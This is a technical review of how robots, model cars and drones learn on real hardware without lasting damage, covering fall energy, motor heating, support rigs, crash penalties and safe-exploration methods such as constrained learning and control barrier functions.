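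A leg broke off during one of the trials, and the experimenters repaired it within ten minutes and continued the run. Lupu and colleagues place the break in the SARSA(λ) trials in one passage and in a SAC run in another. They noticed a missing screw, which may have put extra load on the leg. This is the only broken part they report from the trials with both algorithms, which lasted 20 hours in total.

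Quick repair is also a form of protection, because it limits the consequences of damage even though it doesn't prevent it. It is practical here because anyone with a 3D printer can make another leg, and a complete robot takes only two to five hours to assemble. Lupu and colleagues note that commercial robots can take a long time to repair and cost a lot. A ten-minute repair still requires someone nearby, so it doesn't allow a robot to learn unattended overnight.

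### Why the cheaper knee motor overheats

The torque that a knee needs to hold the robot up depends on how much weight rests on it and how far the leg leans:

τ = (mg/n) · L · sin θ

Here m is the robot's mass, g is gravity, n is the number of legs on the ground, L is the length of the lower leg and θ is its angle from vertical. The Lite version weighs 0.98 kg and has 16 cm lower legs. With two legs on the ground at 45°, each knee needs

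(0.98 × 9.81 / 2) × 0.16 × 0.71 = 0.54 newton-metres

The motor can sustain its nominal torque of 0.28 newton-metres without overheating. It can briefly produce up to 1.4 newton-metres, so the robot stands and walks normally at first, but the motor can overheat if the load continues. The heat in its windings grows roughly with the square of its torque. At 0.54 newton-metres, the knee motor produces (0.54/0.28)², or almost four times, as much heat as at its nominal torque. Even if each leg carries the body only half of the time, the average is nearly twice the heat produced at nominal torque.

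With all four feet on the ground, the requirement drops to 0.27, just inside the limit. The robot could also sustain a two-legged stance if its lower legs stayed within about 21° of vertical, but a reward based only on progress does not favor that stance.

The main version needs 0.66 newton-metres at each knee, and Lupu and colleagues report a nominal torque of 0.82 newton-metres for its motor. By the same reasoning, the motor produces about two thirds of the heat it can sustain. The actual robot's margin may differ, because the parts list names a different variant of the motor from the one in this calculation.

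In the stall test that shut down a Lite knee motor, the stronger motors kept running for the full hour, although their temperature spiked toward their 80 °C limit. Metal heat sinks lowered those spikes but had helped little on the Lite version, probably because its motors' plastic cases trap heat.

The Lite robot learned to walk in all five SAC trials, even with an undersized motor. The thermal shut-off can protect the motor, but it also interrupts the run.

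### From a self-stable walker to a foam floor

In 2004, Russ Tedrake, Teresa Weirui Zhang and Sebastian Seung used a biped whose mechanics made learning easier. It was a *passive dynamic walker*, a machine whose build lets it walk even with its controller switched off (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022, *A Walk in the Park*). The learning software only had to improve a gait that the body already produced. This protects the robot because a poor policy has less opportunity to make it fall, but the approach requires a body built around one particular motion.

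Later robots had to find the gait themselves. Smith and colleagues list two earlier projects with the Minitaur, a simple four-legged robot. In one, the robot learned to walk in about two hours, with people resetting it by hand. In the other, it had a built-in way to reset itself and learned to walk in about an hour and a half.

Smith and colleagues then taught a Unitree A1, a more complex four-legged robot with twelve motors, in about 20 minutes. They ran four trials on foam tiles and also trained the robot on a mattress, wood mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. The protection consisted of several parts:

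- The hip that swings each leg sideways could move only about 11° to either side of its default angle, and the other two joints in the leg about 23°.
- The software ended an episode when the body tilted more than 30° forward, backward or sideways.
- A separate policy, learned earlier, then stood the robot up again.
- A printed shell protected the body.

The narrow joint ranges also helped the robot learn. In simulation, a policy with access to the full ranges made no progress. Smith and colleagues left out the usual low-pass filter because it slowed learning, as expected from the earlier objection about the filter's hidden memory.

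Smith and colleagues also bent the real robot's legs more deeply in its default pose than they had in simulation, and the robot failed less often. The deeper bend lowers the body, by about a fifth if the upper and lower legs are equally long, so the robot has less far to fall.

At first, the reward was based on speed along the robot's own forward axis. The A1 learned to dive onto its head, because diving pointed that axis at the floor and the fall counted as forward speed. Smith and colleagues solved this by measuring speed along the ground. The new formula has no safety term, but it no longer rewards this dangerous behavior.

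Ending the episode after a fall also discourages falling, even without an explicit penalty. The A1 earned up to 1 point per step for walking at the right speed. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a long walk is worth up to 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100 points, and a robot that falls gets no more points in that episode. The Open Ant's task continues after a fall, so the robot loses only the progress it would have made in the time it takes to get moving again.

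Extra legs can help prevent falls, rather than just soften them as padding does. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) describe an earlier six-legged robot that learned to walk within 20 minutes without falling. It was rewarded only for speed, and they attribute its stability to the number of legs.

### A robot arm that holds up a humanoid

Humanoids are much less stable than robots with four or six legs. Researchers often suspend them from a fixed frame, which can drag the robot off balance when it tries to walk away. *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the frame with a robot arm. Four elastic ropes connect the arm to the shoulders of a ToddlerBot, a humanoid 56 cm tall and weighing 3.4 kg. A force sensor lets the arm follow the robot as it moves sideways or back and forth, while a treadmill keeps the robot within reach. If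 the robot leans too far or pulls hard on the ropes, the arm lifts it and the software starts again.

The arm gradually lowers its hand by 2 cm during training, so the robot has to support more of its own weight. Hu and colleagues compared this with other schedules:

- With the arm high throughout, the reward rose quickly, but performance collapsed when they lowered the arm for testing. The policy had learned to rely on the ropes.
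- With the arm low from the start, the robot fell often and learned more slowly.
- An arm that did not follow the robot often dragged it back.

In a walking test after training with the gradual schedule, the average vertical pull on the ropes was 0.95 newtons, about 3% of the robot's weight, so the ropes were no longer carrying it.

After learning to walk in simulation, the robot doubled its walking speed in 20 minutes of real-world training. This training adjusted only a small set of numbers the policy uses to represent the robot's body and the floor. In a second task, the robot learned from scratch to swing by pumping its legs. This took 15 minutes, but the robot was hanging from the ropes and could not fall to the floor.

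Neither reward had a safety term. The experiments show that a support can replace such a term for a small humanoid, but they don't show that a humanoid can learn to walk from scratch this way. Hu and colleagues mention an earlier project by Michael Bloesch and others, in which a simpler humanoid with 20 joints did learn to move forward on real hardware.

### How often robots fall while they learn

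The claim that a robot can survive its falls is hard to judge without knowing how often it fell. Lupu and colleagues don't report how many times the Open Ant fell. Smith and colleagues say only that the A1 fell much less often on the mattress than on the foam tiles, and they don't count how often people lifted it back into the training area. Hu and colleagues report no totals for falls, human interventions or repairs.

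In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) taught HoneyBadger, a 12 kg four-legged robot, to walk in eight minutes. They report between 15 and 39 falls per run, each of which required a person to intervene. They also kept a filter on the policy's commands because the early policies jittered enough to endanger the robot, so the learning still had an algorithmic constraint.

Bohlinger and colleagues tried two kinds of action in simulation. When the policy set joint angles directly, the robot reached 1.5 metres per second but fell several times. It never fell when the policy only adjusted a ready-made trotting rhythm, but it reached only about 0.75 metres per second. Like the KUKA arm's stroke planner, the built-in rhythm protected the robot but limited its speed.

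The best fall counts for humanoids come from simulation. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained virtual copies of two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to walk from scratch. The robots needed about 13 minutes of data and fell about 440 times each, or roughly once every two seconds. Almost all of the falls happened before the robots could walk, so faster learning also meant fewer falls. Without two of the method's improvements, the average number of falls rose to over 2,000, and half of the runs failed to produce a walking robot within 83 minutes.

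*ToddlerBot* (2025), the paper that introduced Hu and colleagues' robot, reports that it withstands up to seven falls before something breaks. Each repair takes 21 minutes of printing and 14 minutes of assembly. At that rate, 440 falls would cause at least 62 breakages and require about 36 hours of repairs to get 13 minutes of useful data. The elastic ropes therefore matter even for a robot this small and easy to fix.

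The same tests show that heat can make a robot fall as well as damage its motors. The robot stepped in place for up to 19 minutes without falling, but as its motors warmed up, they began to respond differently from those in its training, and it fell more often.

*Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports a sturdier robot. It fell 38 times on surfaces such as concrete and unpaved roads and failed only twice, which its builders blame on loose screws and glue. After most falls, they had it running again within five seconds. At that rate, 440 falls would cause about 23 failures, but 38 falls is a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18% per fall. The robot was also running policies learned in simulation, and a robot running an untrained policy might fall in more awkward positions.

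### Why bigger robots are harder to protect

The energy of a fall is

E = m · g · h

where h is how far the robot's centre of mass drops. The table assumes a drop of half the robot's height, which is crude but treats every robot the same way. The last row is an imaginary robot the size of an adult.

| Robot | Mass | Height | Energy of a fall | Energy per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Ant | 1.2 kg | 0.25 m | 1.5 J | 1.2 J |
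| ToddlerBot | 3.4 kg | 0.56 m | 9 J | 2.7 J |
| HoneyBadger | 12 kg | 0.40 m | 24 J | 2.0 J |
| Unitree G1 | 35 kg | 1.3 m | 223 J | 6.4 J |
| Adult-sized humanoid | 70 kg | 1.7 m | 584 J | 8.3 J |

The adult-sized robot falls with about 400 times the energy of the Open Ant, but only about seven times the energy per kilogram. Energy per kilogram gives a fairer comparison of the damage because a bigger robot also has more material to absorb the blow. Doubling every dimension of a robot makes it eight times heavier and doubles its drop, so the fall has sixteen times the energy, or twice as much per kilogram.

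A robot that falls farther also needs thicker padding. If foam stops the body evenly over a distance d after a fall from height h, the average deceleration is h/d times gravity. The Open Ant drops 12.5 cm, so foam that compresses by 2 cm stops it at about 6 times gravity. The same 2 cm would stop a G1 at over 30 times gravity. To match the Open Ant's deceleration, the foam would have to compress by more than 10 cm, and a floor that soft is hard to walk on.

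A humanoid's head can hit even harder than the drop suggests. If a robot of height H topples like a stiff, uniform pole, its centre of mass drops by H/2 and the energy goes into rotation. The top then hits the floor at

v = √(3gH)

When a 1.3-metre robot topples over, its head hits the ground at about 6.2 metres per second, faster than if it had dropped from that height. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) lists bent joints, cracked housings and long downtime among the results of a G1 falling over. Some researchers have responded with policies that change how the robot lands. The policy in *SafeFall* (2025), for example, turns a G1 to land on its rigid torso and keeps its cameras off the ground.

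Oversized motors are also harder to fit in larger robots. The knee torque in the earlier formula is proportional to weight times leg length, so it also grows sixteenfold when a robot doubles in size. If a motor's torque grows in proportion to its mass, a motor that doubles in every dimension produces only eight times the torque. The builder then has to devote a larger share of the robot's weight to motors, which makes it fall harder.

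A support scales better, though it has to be strong. Suppose a robot's legs give way just as an elastic rope begins to take the load. The robot drops a distance x before the rope has absorbed all the energy, so mgx = ½kx², where k is the rope's stiffness. The peak force kx is then 2mg, twice the robot's weight, which is nearly 700 newtons for a G1. Any slack in the rope makes the force higher. The arm that Hu and colleagues used can carry only 5 kg, but they note that some industrial arms lift up to 600 kg, and they suggest a bridge crane with a force sensor for large humanoids. They have not tested either.

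The heaviest of these robots to learn on real hardware did so with safety terms. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong trained a 60 kg four-legged Unitree B1 to walk from scratch within an hour, and it never fell. Their software gives the reward for speed less weight as the body tilts. In the simplest case, with one kind of tilt, the weight is

1 − (tilt/limit)²

with a limit of roughly 10°. At half the limit, speed keeps three quarters of its weight, and at the limit it counts for nothing and the policy can only improve its score by levelling the body. They also used a support rig, so the penalties were not the only protection. Their argument for adding them is that a robot without spare legs, or one that a fall could destroy, needs safety constraints in its reward from the start.

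## Cars and drones that learn at speed in the real world

A car rarely falls over while it learns, but it can hit a wall at full speed. The energy it brings to the wall is

E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed. A 3 kg model car at 5 metres per second carries 37.5 joules, as much as if someone had dropped it from 1.3 metres. A 1,500 kg car at that speed carries 18,750 joules, or 500 times as much.

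The energy per kilogram is the same for both cars, and a full-size car has more bodywork to absorb it. But the larger car does more damage to its surroundings. By the spring formula used earlier for collisions, F = v√(km), it hits a wall of the same stiffness with about 22 times the force. Speed matters even more than mass, because doubling the speed quadruples the energy. Most researchers who let vehicles learn by crashing have therefore used small ones and kept them fairly slow.

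### A model car that practises on its own

Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues (2023), in *FastRLAP*, taught a one-tenth-scale car to race through buildings and around trees. The car has a forward-facing camera and receives the distance and direction to the next of a few checkpoints along the course. Ten times a second, a model-free policy chooses a target speed and a steering angle. The reward at each step is

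r = v · u − (penalty for getting stuck) − (penalty for a collision)

where v is the car's velocity and u is an arrow of length 1 that points to the next checkpoint. The collision penalty is 0.2 times the sideways acceleration. With speeds in metres per second, driving straight toward the checkpoint at 3.5 earns 3.5 points per step, and a jolt of 20 metres per second squared costs 4. A crash of that size therefore costs little more than one good step. Getting stuck costs 10.

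The software detects a collision when the sideways acceleration exceeds a threshold. The threshold must be higher than the acceleration in an ordinary bend, which is about 6 metres per second squared for a car taking a 2-metre radius at 3.5 metres per second, so the software may miss gentle scrapes. The car counts as stuck if it has moved less than half a metre in three seconds. In either case, a short script picks a random steering angle and reverses the car a short distance. The policy could not do this itself because it can only drive forwards.

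The car could mechanically reach nearly 30 metres per second, but the researchers capped its speed at 3.5 indoors and 4.5 outdoors for safety. A crash at 30 would have about 73 times the energy of one at 3.5.

They also kept each command within 0.2 of the previous one, on a scale from −1 to 1, so the policy needs at least a second to go from one extreme to the other. The limit resembles an action filter, but it was meant to help the policy learn, because the car's motor controllers already smoothed out faster changes. The policy also receives its previous action as an input, which avoids a problem with ordinary filters, whose memory is hidden from the policy.

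### What the car learned from earlier data

Stachowicz and colleagues first trained the policy's image-processing network on RECON, a dataset recorded on a different robot that people drove slowly outdoors. This taught the network to pick out features such as obstacles and free space, but not how to drive fast. They then froze the network and drove the car around each new course once at low speed. That lap supplied the checkpoints and half of the data in every training batch.

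They also trained the car on a small indoor course with parts of this preparation missing.

| Version | First lap | Best lap | Collisions | Collisions per lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 117 s | 10.9 s | 126 | 2.7 |
| Network trained on general photographs | 50 s | 19.7 s | 168 | 6.5 |
| No earlier image training | 233 s | 12.7 s | 174 | 9.7 |
| No slow lap | 239 s | 16.0 s | 206 | 22.9 |

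The earlier data probably prevented many crashes, although the last column exaggerates the effect. The full method completed about 46 laps and the version without the slow lap only about nine, so clumsy early laps make up more of the second version's average. The car still learned a fairly fast lap without the earlier image training, which suggests that the recordings mainly saved time and prevented collisions.

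### Lap times and collisions

Training usually took less than 20 minutes, though Stachowicz and colleagues give 30 or 40 minutes for some results. They report that nobody had to intervene. The human driver in this table watched the car from outside.

| Course | Slow lap | Best learned lap | Median of last five laps | Human driver | Total collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpeted building, 70 m | 54 s | 32.7 s | 39.0 s | 25 s | 82 |
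| Slippery tiled building, 120 m | 70 s | 44.2 s | 65.7 s | 43 s | 135 |
| Small indoor course | 17 s | 10.9 s | 11.7 s | 7 s | 126 |
| Around a building, 60 m | 43 s | 17.1 s | 22.7 s | 18 s | Not given |
| Among trees, 120 m | 160 s | 62.1 s | 94.0 s | 40 s | Not given |

The paper's description of the learned laps as within 5% of the expert's is true only of the best laps on two courses. The human was much faster on the other three. When a person drove the small course using only the view from the car, their best lap was 11.1 seconds, slightly slower than the policy's. On that course, the policy may be about as good as a person with the same view.

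The car kept learning through 343 detected collisions on the three indoor courses. Assuming the car had a mass of 3 kg, each collision involved at most about 18 joules of energy. The researchers did not report whether parts broke or wore out, so it is hard to tell how much repair this kind of practice requires.

They acknowledge that their system does not handle safety explicitly and that a larger vehicle could seriously damage itself. The reward does penalize high acceleration, which counts as a safety term under the earlier definition. This is a borderline case, because they added the penalty because collisions slow the car down, not to protect it from damage.

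### How much a learning algorithm should avoid crashes

If a car can drive away from a crash, always putting crash avoidance ahead of speed makes it slower than necessary. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) worked out how much future reward the car should lose for a recoverable crash, in addition to any penalty in the reward itself.

Learning algorithms commonly end the episode at a collision, as the A1's did after a fall, so they count all later reward as lost. In reality, the car loses only the time it spends recovering. If recovery takes τ steps and γ is the discount factor, the fraction lost is

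1 − γ^τ

With a γ of 0.99 and an average recovery of 38 steps, or about two seconds, this comes to 32%. Ignoring the recovery time would also be a mistake, because the penalty would then be the only thing discouraging crashes. In simulation, policies trained that way crashed in every test episode. Those trained with the usual rule crashed in 70% to 87% of episodes, depending on the course, and those trained with the new rule in 3% to 33%. The new rule also made the car faster.

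The formula assumes that the car always recovers. Suppose instead that each crash has a probability q of wrecking it for good. The fraction lost is then

1 − (1 − q)γ^τ

If 10% of crashes destroy the car, the loss rises from 32% to 39%. If every crash destroys it, the loss is 100% and the usual rule is correct. Choosing the right crash penalty for a real vehicle would therefore require knowing how often crashes destroy it.

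Honda and colleagues also trained a real one-tenth-scale car on a slippery indoor track. Flexible duct hoses formed the walls, a cap limited the car to 3 metres per second, and a conventional controller reversed it away from the wall after each crash. People only placed the car on the track and changed its batteries. After training, the car averaged 2.0 metres per second, compared with 1.4 under the usual rule, but the researchers trained only one policy with each rule.

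The real car used a model-based algorithm, TD-MPC2. In simulation, the same idea helped on two courses and hurt on a third when used with the model-free soft actor-critic. The reward included a collision penalty worth ten steps of driving at the speed of impact. The experiment therefore shows that a small car can keep practising after crashes, but it does not show that the car can do without a safety term.

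### Removing the speed cap

In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) let a one-tenth-scale racing car learn without a speed limit, and it exceeded 6.5 metres per second. At 3 kg, a car moving at that speed has about 63 joules of kinetic energy, more than three times that of the FastRLAP car at its indoor limit. They describe earlier cars that learned on real tracks at about 2 metres per second, including one guarded by a supervisor program.

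The policy was trained with soft actor-critic, but a conventional controller did much of the driving. The policy could adjust the controller's steering by up to about 9° and its speed by between −0.5 and +2 metres per second. After 20 minutes of training, lap times were up to 11.5% shorter than with the best earlier method. Without the conventional controller, the policy needed about three times as much training and ended up slightly slower.

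The software defined the edge of the track as a line, with a run-off area between it and the physical barriers. If the centre of the rear axle crossed the line, the conventional controller took over and steered the car back. It also took over if the angle between the car's heading and the planned path grew too large. The software raised the angle limit after each completed lap and lowered it after each departure from the track.

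The heading limit matters because only the part of the velocity perpendicular to the barrier drives the car into it. If the car approaches at speed v and angle θ to the barrier, that part is v·sin θ, and it accounts for sin²θ of the car's kinetic energy. This share is about 3% at 10° and 50% at 45°. A car can therefore scrape along a wall at a speed that would wreck it in a head-on crash.

The reward also penalised leaving the track and triggering the heading limit. This car, the fastest of the three model cars, relied on algorithmic constraints as well as a forgiving track. Hildisch and colleagues did not test whether it could survive without the constraints.

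### A safety driver in a full-size car

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018), a project by the company Wayve, used a Renault Twizy, an electric two-seater that weighs 500 kg. A person sat in the vehicle and took over before it crashed. The policy received a camera image, the speed and the steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and target speed.

Each episode worked as follows:

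1. The policy drives along a 250-metre stretch of private road, with exploration noise added to its commands.
2. If the car leaves its lane and cannot recover, the safety driver takes control by braking, steering, pressing the accelerator or using an emergency stop. The episode then ends.
3. The driver puts the car back in the middle of the lane while the computer updates the policy.

The reward was forward speed, with no penalty for leaving the lane. After a takeover, the car lost only the reward it would have gone on to earn, as the A1 did after a fall. With a discount factor of 0.9, that loss was at most the reward from about ten steps of driving.

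Kendall and colleagues also had to choose exploration noise that suited the driver, and they used noise between the "white" and "red" kinds. More variable noise would have let the car explore more widely, but it would have made the car's movements harder for the driver to anticipate.

The learning algorithm was model-free and started with random weights. It needed 35 episodes, or 37 minutes, to learn from raw images, and 11 episodes, or 15 minutes, when a second network compressed each image into a short list of numbers. The table compares the best result from each method with two simple policies.

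| Policy | Takeovers in 250 m |
|---|---|
| Random commands | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 0 |

When the car followed random commands, the driver had to take over about every 7 metres. The researchers had also done much of the preparation in a driving simulator, where they chose the learning settings and found that ending episodes early led to better policies. The real car therefore avoided many of the failures involved in getting the method to work.

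An episode also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h (about 2.8 metres per second). At that speed, the Twizy has about 1,930 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 100 times as much as the model car at 3.5 metres per second, assuming the model weighs 3 kg. At 10 km/h, the Twizy travels just over half a metre in the fifth of a second that a person needs to react. At its top speed of 80 km/h, it would travel 4.4 metres, which is more than the width of most lanes. A safety driver, like an emergency stop on a robot arm, therefore works best at low speed.

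This driver would be in any crash, unlike the person correcting a robot arm with a mouse. The researchers measured takeovers and distance but did not measure damage. The experiment shows that a full-size car can learn without a safety term in its reward, as long as a person prevents crashes.

### A drone that crashed 11,500 times

A collision can also make a drone fall. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) accepted this risk and flew a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a cheap hobby drone, into objects in 20 indoor environments. They collected 11,500 collisions in 40 hours of flight, about one every 12 or 13 seconds.

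The drone chose a random direction, flew straight until its accelerometer detected a collision, returned to its starting position and chose another direction. The software labelled camera images from the beginning of each flight as safe to continue and those from just before the collision as unsafe. It then trained a neural network to tell them apart. Later, the drone flew using this network and added its new collisions to the data.

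This is *self-supervised learning*, in which the software creates its own labels, and not reinforcement learning. The network learned to answer a yes-or-no question about each image. A fixed rule then chose which direction to move by comparing the network's answers for the left part, the right part and the whole of the image. Gandhi and colleagues write that deep reinforcement learning would have needed too much data for this task.

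They compared the drone with people who could see only its camera image, and with a method that estimated the distance to obstacles.

| Place | Crash-trained network | Distance estimates | Human pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass doors | 27.9 m | 3.1 m | 84.0 m |
| Office floor | 54.0 m | 14.0 m | 99.9 m |
| Building entrance | 42.3 m | 13.4 m | 119.6 m |
| Connected corridors | 22.4 m | 11.6 m | 70.6 m |
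| Hallway | 115.2 m | 24.9 m | 95.7 m |
| Hallway with chairs | 86.9 m | 25.5 m | 69.3 m |

The figures are average distances flown before the drone hit something or started flying in small loops. The drone flew farther with the network than with distance estimates everywhere, and farther than with human pilots in both hallways, although each result comes from only five flights.

A plastic hull kept objects away from the crash-trained drone's rotors, but falling to the floor after a collision may do more damage than the collision itself. The drone averaged only about half a metre per second in the tests, calculated as distance divided by time. An impact at that speed has the same energy as a fall from 1.3 cm, so a drone that then drops 1 metre hits the floor with about 80 times as much energy.

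Gandhi and colleagues say the cost of a catastrophic failure is negligible because hulls are cheap and easy to replace, but they don't report how many they replaced. The study is strong evidence that a small drone can gather data by crashing, but it doesn't show that a drone can learn fast flight that way.

### Learning without leaving the air

A drone that already flies can improve in flight. In *Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization*, Preiss, Xie and colleagues (2025) tuned ten controller gains on a 39-gram Crazyflie as it flew an aggressive figure of eight. Like the 2019 air-muscle arm, the drone searched for good gains on the real hardware, but it started with a stable controller, whose gains were half the values an expert had reached over several days of tuning.

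One of their methods was model-free. It keeps a set of gains θ, adds a small random change εh, flies with the new gains for a while and measures the cost J, which is mostly the tracking error. It then updates the gains:

θ_new = θ − (η/ε)(J − J_previous)h

Here η sets the size of the update. If raising a gain reduces the cost from 10 to 8, the difference is −2 and the method raises the gain further. The method keeps the random change the same throughout each trial because fresh noise at every step would mostly cancel out at 500 commands a second, as in the elbow example.

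This method improved the flight, but slowly. M-GAPS, which uses an approximate model of the drone to calculate how each gain affects the error, came close to the expert's path within 8 to 12 seconds. Preiss and colleagues also used M-GAPS on a one-sixth-scale car driving in a circle at only about 1.1 metres per second, where it cut the tracking error to about a fifth in 10 seconds.

In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a drone that raised its peak speed from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second in about 100 seconds of flight, increasing its kinetic energy more than thirteenfold. It started with a cautious policy trained on a simple model, then used its flight data to correct the model and improve the policy. As the drone improved, the software required it to follow the path faster.

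This method had a safety rule and was not model-free. The rule was a *barrier function*, a penalty that grows as the drone approaches a limit, and it restrained how quickly the path sped up. Other fast drones, such as the champion racers, relied more on simulation and did most of their training there.

### What prevented lasting damage

| Experiment | Highest speed or speed cap | Model-free reinforcement learning? | Main protection |
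|---|---|---|---|
| Stachowicz and colleagues | 4.5 m/s | Yes | Small car and speed cap |
| Honda and colleagues | 3.0 m/s | No, on the real car | Small car, soft walls and speed cap |
| Hildisch and colleagues | Over 6.5 m/s | Yes | Run-off area and a controller that takes over |
| Kendall and colleagues | 2.8 m/s | Yes | Safety driver and low speed |
| Gandhi and colleagues | About 0.5 m/s on average in tests | No | Hull and cheap parts |
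| Preiss and colleagues, drone | Not given | One of three methods | Stable starting controller and low mass |
| Ren and colleagues | 7.3 m/s | No | Cautious starting policy and safety barrier |

These protections are inferred from how each experiment worked, because none of the comparisons removed one to see what broke. A useful test would count repairs as well as collisions and repeat the same impacts at increasing speeds. Researchers could then estimate the probability q in the crash formula instead of assuming it is zero.

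Full-size vehicles have since driven faster using policies trained off the vehicle. *TADPO* (2026) describes a full-scale off-road vehicle avoiding obstacles with a policy trained entirely in simulation. *MILER* (2026) reports speeds up to 33.6 km/h with the same general approach. At that speed, a 1,500 kg vehicle would have about 65,000 joules of kinetic energy, so a single crash by an untrained policy could be very expensive.

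## Safe exploration algorithms and their tests on hardware

In *safe exploration*, the learning software itself keeps the robot out of danger while it practises. The fastest model car had a controller that took over near the edge of the track, and the fastest drone learned under a penalty that grew as the drone neared a limit. Safe exploration is the main alternative to a robot body that can withstand damage. Every method needs some knowledge of the danger before the first trial, and the methods differ mostly in what that knowledge is and who has to supply it.

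### Constrained learning

The most common approach gives the robot a second score, called the *cost*, which might be 1 when something breaks and 0 otherwise. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, define the goal of constrained learning as

maximize V subject to C ≤ d

where V is the expected total reward, C is the expected total cost and d is a limit that people choose. A standard way to solve this is to put a price on cost, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ, and to maximize V − λ(C − d). The software adjusts the price as it learns:

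1. The robot performs a batch of episodes, and the software averages their cost.
2. The software updates the policy, counting each unit of cost as a loss of λ points of reward.
3. If the average cost was above d, the software raises λ. If it was below d, the software lowers λ, but never below zero.

Suppose a table-tennis robot can choose between two strokes. A violent stroke earns 10 points and breaks something 3% of the time, while a gentle one earns 8 points and breaks something 0.5% of the time. If each breakage carries a penalty of λ points, the violent stroke is better when 10 − 0.03λ is greater than 8 − 0.005λ, which means when λ is below 80. With an ordinary safety penalty, a person would have to guess λ, but here the person sets the acceptable rate of breakage and the software finds λ.

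### Why a limit on average cost may not protect one robot

If the limit d is 1%, the best permitted policy in this example still uses the violent stroke a fifth of the time, because 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%. Constrained learning maximizes reward subject to the limit, so the policy takes risks up to that limit wherever they increase reward.

A table-tennis training run has about 15,000 episodes, so a limit of 1% per episode permits 150 breakages. Someone running a large fleet of cheap robots might accept that, but a laboratory with only one robot arm could not. Even a limit of 1 in 15,000 leaves a 63% chance of at least one breakage. For a 95% chance of none, the limit would have to be about 1 in 292,000. By the rule of three used earlier for the smash experiments, showing that a policy met that limit would take nearly 880,000 episodes without damage.

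The software also has to measure the cost before it can control it. The table-tennis software updated its policy about once every 85 strokes. If 1% of strokes break something, 43% of 85-stroke batches contain no breakage. After each of those batches, the software lowers λ even though the robot is no safer. Larger batches give better estimates but contain more breakages.

A graded cost helps because the robot can learn from near misses or light contact. However, it can also assign the same total to crashes that do different amounts of damage. If the cost is the energy of a collision, one crash at 3 metres per second counts the same as nine at 1 metre per second, even though the faster crash may snap a steering link and the nine slower ones may do no damage.

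### Correcting one action at a time

A *safety layer*, which Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2018, checks each action before it reaches the motors. It uses a danger signal c, such as a joint angle, and a network trained beforehand to predict how an action a will change that signal by the next step:

c_next ≈ c + g·a

Here g lists how strongly each part of the action affects the signal. If the prediction exceeds the limit C, the layer replaces the action with the nearest one that stays within it:

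a_safe = a − g(c + g·a − C)/|g|²

Suppose two motors move a joint that is at 84° and must not exceed 90°. One unit of the first command adds 4° and one unit of the second adds 3°, so g is (4, 3). The policy outputs (2, 0), which would take the joint to 92°. The layer subtracts (4, 3) × 2/25 and sends (1.68, −0.24), which takes the joint to exactly 90°.

The calculation is fast and changes the action as little as possible. The network needs data on how actions affect the signal, but short, harmless movements can provide it. However, the check covers only the next step. A joint may be at 89° after that step and still be moving much too fast to stop in time, so the danger signal has to include speed as well as angle.

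### A shield for one joint

A shield based on a *control barrier function* includes it. The barrier function h measures how far the robot is from danger, and the shield keeps h at or above zero. For a joint moving at speed ω with an angle θ left before its limit, the stopping formula from the opening section gives

h = √(2αθ) − ω

where α is the braking the joint can count on. With 20° left, the square root, which is the highest safe speed, is about 335° per second if α is 2,800° per second squared, and about 1,058° per second if α is 28,000.

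The shield also controls how quickly the joint may use up its margin. It requires that h fall no faster than κh, where κ is a constant that the engineer chooses. Working out the rate of change of h turns this into a cap on the joint's acceleration:

acceleration ≤ κh − αω/√(2αθ)

At the edge, h is zero and the fraction equals α, so the only permitted action is full braking. Farther away, the result depends on κ. If the weaker joint is moving at 200° per second with 20° left, a κ of 20 per second still lets it accelerate at up to 1,020° per second squared. With a κ of 10 per second, it already has to brake at about 330° per second squared, although it is moving well below the 335° per second from which it could stop in time. A lower κ therefore keeps the joint slower than the stopping formula requires.

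This shield doesn't have to learn from breakages, but people have to know where the limits are, how hard the joint can brake and how quickly it responds. They also need a separate barrier for each danger, because a joint that stays within its own limit can still swing the racket into the table.

### Do safety checks cost speed?

The shield allows a partial test of Büchler and colleagues' claim that cautious settings take away the accelerations a table-tennis player needs. Suppose a joint has 180° between its limits, starts from rest at one end and hits the ball with 20° left. At that point, the weaker joint could be moving at about 947° per second without a shield, but no more than 335° per second with an ideal one. The stronger joint could be moving at its top speed of 1,500° per second without a shield and at 1,058° per second with one.

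These speed losses are large, but without the shield the joint cannot stop in the remaining 20° and hits its limit. Any controller that prevents this has to accept the same maximum speed. If the joint hits the ball halfway through its range, an ideal shield slows neither joint, because each has as much room to brake as it had to accelerate. The stronger joint can even hit at full speed as long as about 40° remain. An exact check therefore reduces speed little by itself. The losses come from weak braking and from settings that apply across the whole range, such as a fixed speed cap low enough for the last 20°.

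Real shields are less exact, mainly because of delay. If the joint keeps moving at speed ω for time t before it starts to brake, it needs ωt + ω²/(2α) degrees to stop. The table gives the highest safe speed when the joint has 20° left.

| Delay before braking | Braking at 2,800°/s² | Braking at 28,000°/s² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 335°/s | 1,058°/s |
| 0.01 s | 308°/s | 815°/s |
| 0.05 s | 223°/s | 355°/s |
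| 0.1 s | 156°/s | 193°/s |

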